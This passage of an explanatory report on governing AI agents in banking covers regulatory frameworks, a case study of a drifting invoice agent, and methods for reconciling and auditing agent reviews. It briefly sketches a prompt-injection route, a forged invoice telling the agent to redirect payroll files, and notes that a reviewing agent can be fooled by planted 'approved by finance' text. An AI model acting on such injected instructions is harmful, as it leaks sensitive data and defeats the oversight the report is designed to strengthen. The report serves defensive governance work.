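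The regulators also promised a request for information that would cover generative and agentic AI in banking. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* explained in June that the request would impose no rules and would only collect comments to help the regulators decide on their next step. It had apparently not appeared by October, when *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* still referred to it as forthcoming. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three regulators, has published its own request that mentions agentic AI. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, that request concerns how the FDIC examines banks' technology, so it isn't the promised joint request.

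The OCC has since filled part of the gap alone. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by consequences, the agent's independence and human oversight more than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

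Several parts of the framework bear on re-approval:

- A bank may reassess an agent's risk whenever a material change occurs. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the possible factors, which include reversibility, financial impact, independence, data sensitivity and the scope of permissions.
- An agent approved for internal research may need another review before it deals with customers or influences decisions.
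- Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026).
- Validating a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or third parties can change its behaviour, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports.

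The third point supports asking about authority separately from harm. The framework is addressed to examiners and shows what they may ask about, but it doesn't bind banks. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

### Small changes that add up

An agent can move far from its approved form through a series of changes that each seem minor. If the owner raises the invoice agent's limit of 200 drafts a day by 10% every quarter, it reaches almost 430 after two years. No single increase seems worth the finance director's time, but by then the agent can draft more than twice as many bad payments before anyone stops it.

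Small changes can add up to a large one unnoticed if each record update also resets the point of comparison. The company should keep the version that the approver signed and compare every later state with it, counting all the updates since. FDA guidance on changes to medical devices likewise calls for comparing the modified device with the version that the agency last cleared. The EU's rules for bank models address a more deliberate form of this problem by forbidding banks to split one material change into several smaller ones. If a bank is unsure which category a change belongs in, it must choose the higher one.

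Srivastava's advice to set a cumulative limit needs a figure. One option is to require re-approval after five record updates or twelve months, whichever comes first. Five is arbitrary, but it means that the approver sees the whole agent again before too many piecemeal changes to the specification accumulate.

A count can still miss changes that are dangerous only in combination. Nannini and colleagues describe a "rule of 2" that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine processing untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. Any two may be acceptable, but with all three, a stranger's message could lead the agent to leak or misuse the data.

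From the start, the invoice agent has read emails from outside the company and sent its own. The payroll access added the missing element. The specification allows emails only to addresses on the supplier register, which limits where payroll data could go. But if the fifth tool can edit those addresses as well as bank details, a forged invoice could contain instructions to change a supplier's email address and then send payroll files to it. A reviewer who assessed each finding separately might rate the unopened folder as untidy and the unused tool as a risk to payments, and miss that together they could expose payroll data.

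### The risk that people avoid the process

Heavier approval requirements give staff more reason to work around them. AWS says a common mistake is making the process so heavy that teams bypass it for urgent changes and create an informal one with no records. It gives no figures on how often this happens, but an engineer with month-end invoices waiting won't willingly spend two weeks getting permission for a five-minute fix.

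A separate emergency route for urgent changes is more useful than dropping approval, which would make things worse because people often make risky changes in a hurry. The Federal Reserve's text accepts that a bank may sometimes need a model before validation is finished. For such cases it suggests telling the people concerned about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An engineer could likewise change an agent at once, provided that the change has an end date, the owner hears about it the same day and somebody reviews it within the week.

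The most important thing to set for an emergency change is an end date. The emergency release on the invoice agent's payments was justified on 10 July, when the clerk went on leave. If it had expired automatically after 14 days, about 30 payments would have gone out without approval instead of 180.

People will describe their changes as minor in order to use the lighter approval routes. Reviewers can check for this each quarter by reclassifying a few changes from the quickest route without seeing the original labels. If staff made a change without any ticket, the reviewer should also ask how long a ticket would have taken. A long wait may mean that the approval process needs repair as well as the agent.

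### Decisions on the seven findings

The company dealt with the fifth tool and the emergency release on the day the reviewer found them, because either could lead to payments it might never recover. The table lists the decision on every finding.

| Finding | Decision | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The model name now points to a newer snapshot | Restoration: pin the approved snapshot by its full identifier. Seek re-approval before moving to a newer one | Nobody authorised the change and no envelope covered it. The approval rested on tests of the older snapshot, and the newer one behaves differently |
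| Two sentences in the prompt sound friendlier | Record update: save the text as version 4 | An approved ticket contains the same wording. It changes nothing in question 4, and the agent still passes its tests |
| A fifth tool can edit suppliers' bank details | Suspend the tool at once, then restoration: remove it and close its account | Nobody authorised it, it adds power to act, and the specification excludes changes to bank details. Its lack of use doesn't make it safe |
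| The agent can read a payroll folder | Restoration: take the agent out of the "finance automation" group | The ticket covers another agent. Payroll is more sensitive than anything in the specification, and invoices don't require it |
| The agent emails suppliers more often | Restoration, through the return to the older snapshot | The emails broke no rule, so the agent needs no separate suspension. Their cause was an unapproved model |
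| 180 of 200 payments above $1,000 had no clerk's approval | Switch off the emergency release at once, then restoration: a clerk approves each payment again | A supervisor may have had authority to cover a short absence, but not to remove the main safeguard for 83 days |
| Purchasing staff rank suppliers by the mismatch list | Restoration: end this use and limit access to the list. Re-approval if purchasing wants a supplier score | The use has a new purpose and affects suppliers' business. The specification excludes vetting, and the list partly reflects the company's own typing errors |

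Some of these restorations could do damage if staff made them carelessly. Removing payroll access from the whole group would stop another agent from preparing payslips, so the access team has to remove only the invoice agent from the group. Deleting the fifth tool from the agent's list would leave its account able to edit the register, so staff have to remove the account too. If the invoice agent gets any approved access through the group, it will need that access granted directly.

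Restoring a setting also doesn't undo what happened while it was wrong. Somebody has to check the 180 payments against purchase orders and suppliers' bank details. Purchasing has to review any supplier it dropped because of the ranking, especially any dropped since 9 September, when the newer snapshot began to inflate the number of mismatches. The owner can also compare the number of emails in three weeks of work after the restoration with the number in the approval period. It should fall from about 400 towards 100, and if it doesn't, the snapshot was not the whole cause.

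The older snapshot could be retired as early as January 2027, so the agent may be able to return to it for only a few months. The finance director will need to see test results for its replacement before then. Those tests should include a new case in which a total doesn't match and the agent has to look for a second purchase order before it writes to the supplier.

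## Running the review and testing whether it works

In the October review, the reviewer found the emergency release and the supplier rankings by reading payment logs and talking to purchasing staff. A busier reviewer might have checked only the agent's settings and signed off. To get reliable results every quarter, an organisation needs named people for each job and a way to test whether its reviews catch what they should.

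### Who prepares, explains, decides and signs

Four people share the review of the invoice agent. An IT analyst who had no part in building it takes the exports and lists the differences. The accounts payable manager, who owns the agent, explains each difference with help from the engineers. The manager can accept a record update, but the finance director decides on re-approval. A compliance officer then signs to confirm that every difference has a decision and a deadline.

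The engineer who built the agent shouldn't be the only reviewer, even if everyone trusts them. Whoever typed the short model name in July thought it was correct and would probably have thought so again in October. Builders also have a reason to call their own changes minor. They still need to take part, because they often know why a setting exists when no ticket explains it.

The FSI-AgentGov playbook *Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)* has 23 tests in seven families. It requires signatures from three different people, and the review stops if one person signs twice. The preparer attests that they ran the tests and did not alter the exports. The validator attests that they reran at least one test from each family and got the same result. The compliance officer attests that any remaining gaps are acceptable or have a dated plan.

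A companion document, *Control 1.2 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Registration Plane Integrity)*, covers agents' accounts and permissions. The agent's owner runs the tests and signs the record. A business sponsor, who confirms that the agent is still needed, and a compliance officer also sign. Neither of them attests to repeating a test, so the inventory playbook is the better model.

The registration playbook has one rule worth copying. The account that runs the checks may not hold permission to change anything, and a named person makes any repairs separately. But the playbook's list of permissions for that account includes `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All`, with a note that it is for reading only. The note doesn't stop the account from making changes, so a company should look for a read-only permission.

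No regulator wrote these working instructions, which are hosted on GitHub Pages. The inventory playbook warns that a clean run doesn't guarantee compliance and that firms must recalibrate its thresholds. It also has small errors. For example, several tests depend on a preliminary check called PRE-07, but the document defines only six such checks. A company should try the playbooks on a few agents before adopting them.

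### Deadlines, and owners who don't respond

The inventory playbook sets deadlines by severity: five business days for critical findings, 14 business days for high ones, 30 days for medium ones and the next review for cosmetic ones. A company also needs deadlines for each type of outcome, because a restoration and a re-approval finish in different ways. The invoice agent's company might use these:

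| Outcome | Deadline | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of a dangerous part | Same day | A test call that fails |
| Restoration | Five working days, or 30 days if the difference is harmless meanwhile | A new export that matches the baseline |
| Record update | Two working days after the decision | A new version of the specification that cites the ticket |
| Re-approval | 30 days, with the agent at its baseline until then | A signed decision with test results attached |

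Someone other than the person who made the repair should check the proof. If a restoration misses its deadline, the company should switch off the affected part of the agent.

Reviews often stall because an owner has left or doesn't reply. The inventory playbook's strictest tier allows five business days to replace a departed owner. If the backup owner has also left, the departed owner's manager takes over provisionally within 72 hours. The playbook also calls for retiring an agent that has stayed in draft too long if its owner doesn't respond within 14 days.

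Automatic retirement suits an unfinished draft better than an agent that handles 30 payments a day. If a live agent's owner doesn't reply, the reviewer should never treat the silence as agreement that a difference is acceptable. The reviewer could contact the backup owner after five working days and the owner's manager after ten. If nobody has answered after 15, the company can suspend the agent's power to act until somebody accepts responsibility.

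### The evidence file

An outsider should be able to repeat the comparison from the saved file and get the same list of differences. For that, the file needs:

- every export, with its date, its source and the command or query that produced it
- the exact baseline version and its signed approval
- the comparison script and any formatting rules
- the full list of differences, including the ones that tickets explained
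- copies of those tickets as they stood on the day, because people can edit tickets later
- test results, and the method for choosing any random sample
- each decision, with its reasons and the name of the person who made it
- proof of each repair

A new export of the agent's effective permissions and the record of a failed attempt to open the folder would prove that the payroll access had been removed.

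The inventory playbook keeps its files in unalterable storage for three to seven years, depending on which rules apply. Each open exception has a record with an owner, an expiry date and an event that triggers a retest. A short summary explains each type of mismatch and notes whether it has become more or less common over the last three reviews. This trend is useful because a number that looks acceptable in one quarter may have doubled since the spring.

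The file is sensitive because it describes the agent's weaknesses and may include supplier data. Under the playbook, internal auditors therefore get a full version and regulators get a redacted one, with a record of each redaction and the reason for it.

### How an auditor tests the review

Auditors ask two questions about a control such as a quarterly reconciliation, and one is whether its design could catch the differences that matter. To test this, an auditor can take each line of the specification and look for the step in the review that would expose a change to it. A review that compared October's export only with July's would fail this test because it would miss the short model name.

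The auditor also tests whether the review ran as designed by checking the dates, the signatures and the proof of repairs, then repeating part of the comparison from the saved exports. An export dated two days after the sign-off, for example, can show that somebody wrote up the review afterwards. The inventory playbook allows at most 100 days for a quarterly check, so auditors can tell when one is late.

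Auditors of financial controls commonly examine two of a quarterly control's four runs, though this is a convention, not a fixed rule, and riskier controls require more evidence. If reviewers skipped one quarter, a random sample of two would include it only half the time. Confirming that all four reviews happened takes little effort, so an auditor can do that and repeat only two of them in detail.

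The playbook adds its own quarterly audit, in which internal auditors check randomly chosen agents without relying on the preparer's evidence. They record the random seed so that anyone can reproduce the sample. On the strictest tier, they examine 60 active agents or 10% of the total, whichever is smaller, which is only four or five for a company with 44 agents. New agents get a separate, fuller check, but once the invoice agent is no longer new, it has about a one-in-ten chance of selection each quarter. A small company should always include the agents that can move money in the audit.

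### Research on people who review access

There is little research on people reviewing AI agents, but there is some on access reviews, in which managers confirm or remove their staff's access to company systems. Reviewers at one company removed only 1.2% of the rights they looked at. In interviews for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), ten specialists estimated the typical share of excessive rights at 22.8% on average. The gap suggests that reviewers approved rights without scrutiny, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody knew how many of that company's rights were excessive.

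Baumer and colleagues therefore ran a study in which they knew which access rights were excessive. They asked 102 university students, most with a background in business computing and IT security, to manage a fictional marketing department. Each student reviewed 160 access rights, of which 80 were excessive. A short document described each team's work and contained enough information to decide every case correctly.

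The students took 22 minutes on average and kept 56% of the rights, when the correct share was 50%. The published averages imply that they removed about 60 of the 80 excessive rights, along with nine or ten legitimate ones, so about 82% of their decisions were correct. The paper reports 91% accuracy, but its measure also counts 232 rights that nobody held and no student reviewed. By that measure, accuracy was already 87% before the review began.

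Two students kept the preselected answer for all 160 rights, one on a screen that preselected "accept" and the other on a screen that preselected "reject". Preselecting "reject" led students to remove more rights, but it didn't significantly change accuracy. Preselecting either answer cut the average time.

Time spent was not clearly related to accuracy across the whole group. But the six students who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77% on the paper's measure, below the 87% they started with. Students also had a fair idea of how well they had done, so it may be worth asking reviewers how confident they are.

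Better software may not make reviews much more accurate. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) compared a new review screen with two commercial products in a study of 340 people. The new screen made reviews more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but it improved accuracy in only one of seven tasks and reduced it in another.

These results apply most directly to long lists of agent permissions. They are weaker evidence about judging a changed prompt, which takes different knowledge. A reviewer who gets a short list of differences also has an easier job than a student with 160 undifferentiated rights. In other ways the students had it easier, because half of the rights they reviewed were wrong, which gave them good reason to stay alert, everything they needed was on one page, and removing a right didn't annoy a real colleague.

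A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that people stop scrutinising a system because it is usually right, and that memos telling them to be careful won't change this. It recommends random manual checks outside the normal queue, so reviewers can't predict which cases will get a second look. It gives no data on how well such checks work, but a company can collect its own.

### Planting known differences

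The most direct test of a review is to plant differences and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose an internal auditor plants ten across the company's agents before the January 2027 review. The ten include a short model name, a deleted "not" in a prompt, an extra tool, folder access inherited from a group, a missing approval rule and a ticket that covers the wrong agent.

The test must not create a real danger. The auditor can safely plant differences by editing copies of the exports before anyone fingerprints them, and keeping the originals. This doesn't test whether the exports themselves are complete, which requires a decoy agent with fake supplier records and no connection to real payments. The auditor keeps a dated list of the planted differences where the reviewers can't see it, then removes all the differences after the test and confirms they are gone.

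Suppose the reviewers find eight of the ten. Their measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, so the review might catch nearly everything or miss more than half. Even ten out of ten would be consistent with a true rate as low as 69%. If the company plants ten every quarter and reviewers find 32 of 40 over a year, the interval narrows to between 64% and 91%.

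The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real differences the reviewers missed. If they find four and their detection rate is 80%, there were probably about five (4 ÷ 0.8), so they missed one. At the ends of the interval for the detection rate, the estimate is that they missed none or about five. This works only if the planted differences are about as hard to find as real ones, because obvious ones inflate the detection rate.

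A reviewer could find all ten by flagging everything, so the auditor should also include some properly approved changes and count how many the reviewers flag. It also helps to record whether reviewers chose the right outcome, because a reviewer might find an extra tool and then mistakenly add it to the specification.

With so few cases, the misses are often more useful than the percentage. If both misses were permissions inherited from groups, the export probably leaves those out, and the company can fix the export before the next review.

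### Warning signs

Some signs of a weak review are visible without a test:

- Reviewers report no differences for several quarters.
- Different agents have identical explanations, or the same explanation returns every quarter.
- Reviewers resolve every difference by editing the record.
- Signatures arrive minutes after a long file does.
- The same temporary exception gets a new end date at every review.
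- One person finds nearly all the problems, and the other reviewers find none.

An agent that drifts twice a year on average has about a 22% chance of going three quarters without drifting, so three clean quarters aren't suspicious on their own. For the invoice agent, which has been observed to drift 12 times a year, the chance is about 1 in 8,000. If that agent suddenly has three clean quarters, either the company has fixed the causes of drift or the reviewers have stopped finding it.

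Resolving every discrepancy by updating the record is more worrying, because then nothing counts as drift. An auditor can take five of these updates and check whether changing the record was the right response to each discrepancy.

*Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and other technology professionals, suggests considering less frequent access reviews if they lead to few or insignificant changes. That makes sense if the reviewers are careful, but the company whose reviewers removed 1.2% of rights could have used the same advice to justify reviewing even less often. A company should plant some differences and check whether reviewers find them before it decides that a review with few findings means a clean system.

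### AI agents as reviewers

An AI agent can do much of the slow reading in a reconciliation. It can search hundreds of tickets for one that matches a difference, summarise logs and draft explanations for the owner to check. The Gulf News column argues that fixed rules can't check prompts or policies written in plain language, so something has to interpret them. Ordinary code can still find the changed sentence, and the AI agent can then suggest what the change might do.

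Auditors have been fairly cautious about using AI so far. The research firm Gartner (2026) polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar, and 30% said they used AI for audit testing and 12% for quality assurance reviews.

Accuracy varies enormously between models. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell authorised requests from unauthorised ones. Its largest set of cases gave these results:

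| Model | Unauthorised requests approved (of 436) | Authorised requests refused (of 745) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 258 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 |
| Safeguard | 11 | 168 |

The smaller Qwen model approved 59% of the requests it should have refused, while the larger one made that mistake only once. Safeguard wrongly approved few requests but refused more than a fifth of the legitimate ones, which would give a human reviewer many false alarms. Even the larger Qwen model's score doesn't show that it would do well at reconciliation, because matching changes to tickets is a different task. A company has to test its chosen model on its own cases, and a good way to do so is to plant differences for the model to find.

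A reviewing agent can also be misled by what it reads. If a tool's description includes "approved by finance", the agent may accept that as evidence. It should have to cite the actual ticket for every difference it considers explained, and a person should open those tickets for anything that affects money, sensitive data or oversight. The person should also recheck a random sample of the differences the agent dismissed.

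The reviewing agent needs a read-only account, its own specification and an entry in the inventory. Otherwise, the company could have an unreviewed agent with access to the settings of all the others. The Gulf News column similarly calls for traceable work, clear limits on authority and a person accountable for the conclusion.

Survey evidence suggests that poor checking has consequences. Mitchell (2026), in *Drata finds most firms lack visibility into AI tools*, reports that 71% of 300 IT and security professionals said an AI tool used for compliance work had contributed to a failed audit or a regulatory lapse. Wakefield Research ran the survey for Drata, which sells compliance software and so has an interest in the result. The figure doesn't show how often such tools fail, because a respondent could answer yes after one bad result among hundreds.

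### How many organisations keep an inventory

Many organisations would struggle to start a reconciliation because they have no current list of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry and 32% had records that didn't update in real time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The survey covered 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance disclosed that Strata Identity, which sells identity-management software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

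A quarterly review doesn't need a real-time registry, so up to 53% of these organisations may have had a usable starting point. But records can be incomplete without anyone realising. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 68% of respondents were confident they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The survey had 418 respondents in January 2026, and its sponsor, Token Security, sells software that finds and secures AI agents.

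The 34% figure in the Gulf News column, from a survey by Optro (2026), refers to formal inventories of AI models, not agents. A company could list every model it uses and still not know that three different agents run on one of them, each with its own tools and permissions.
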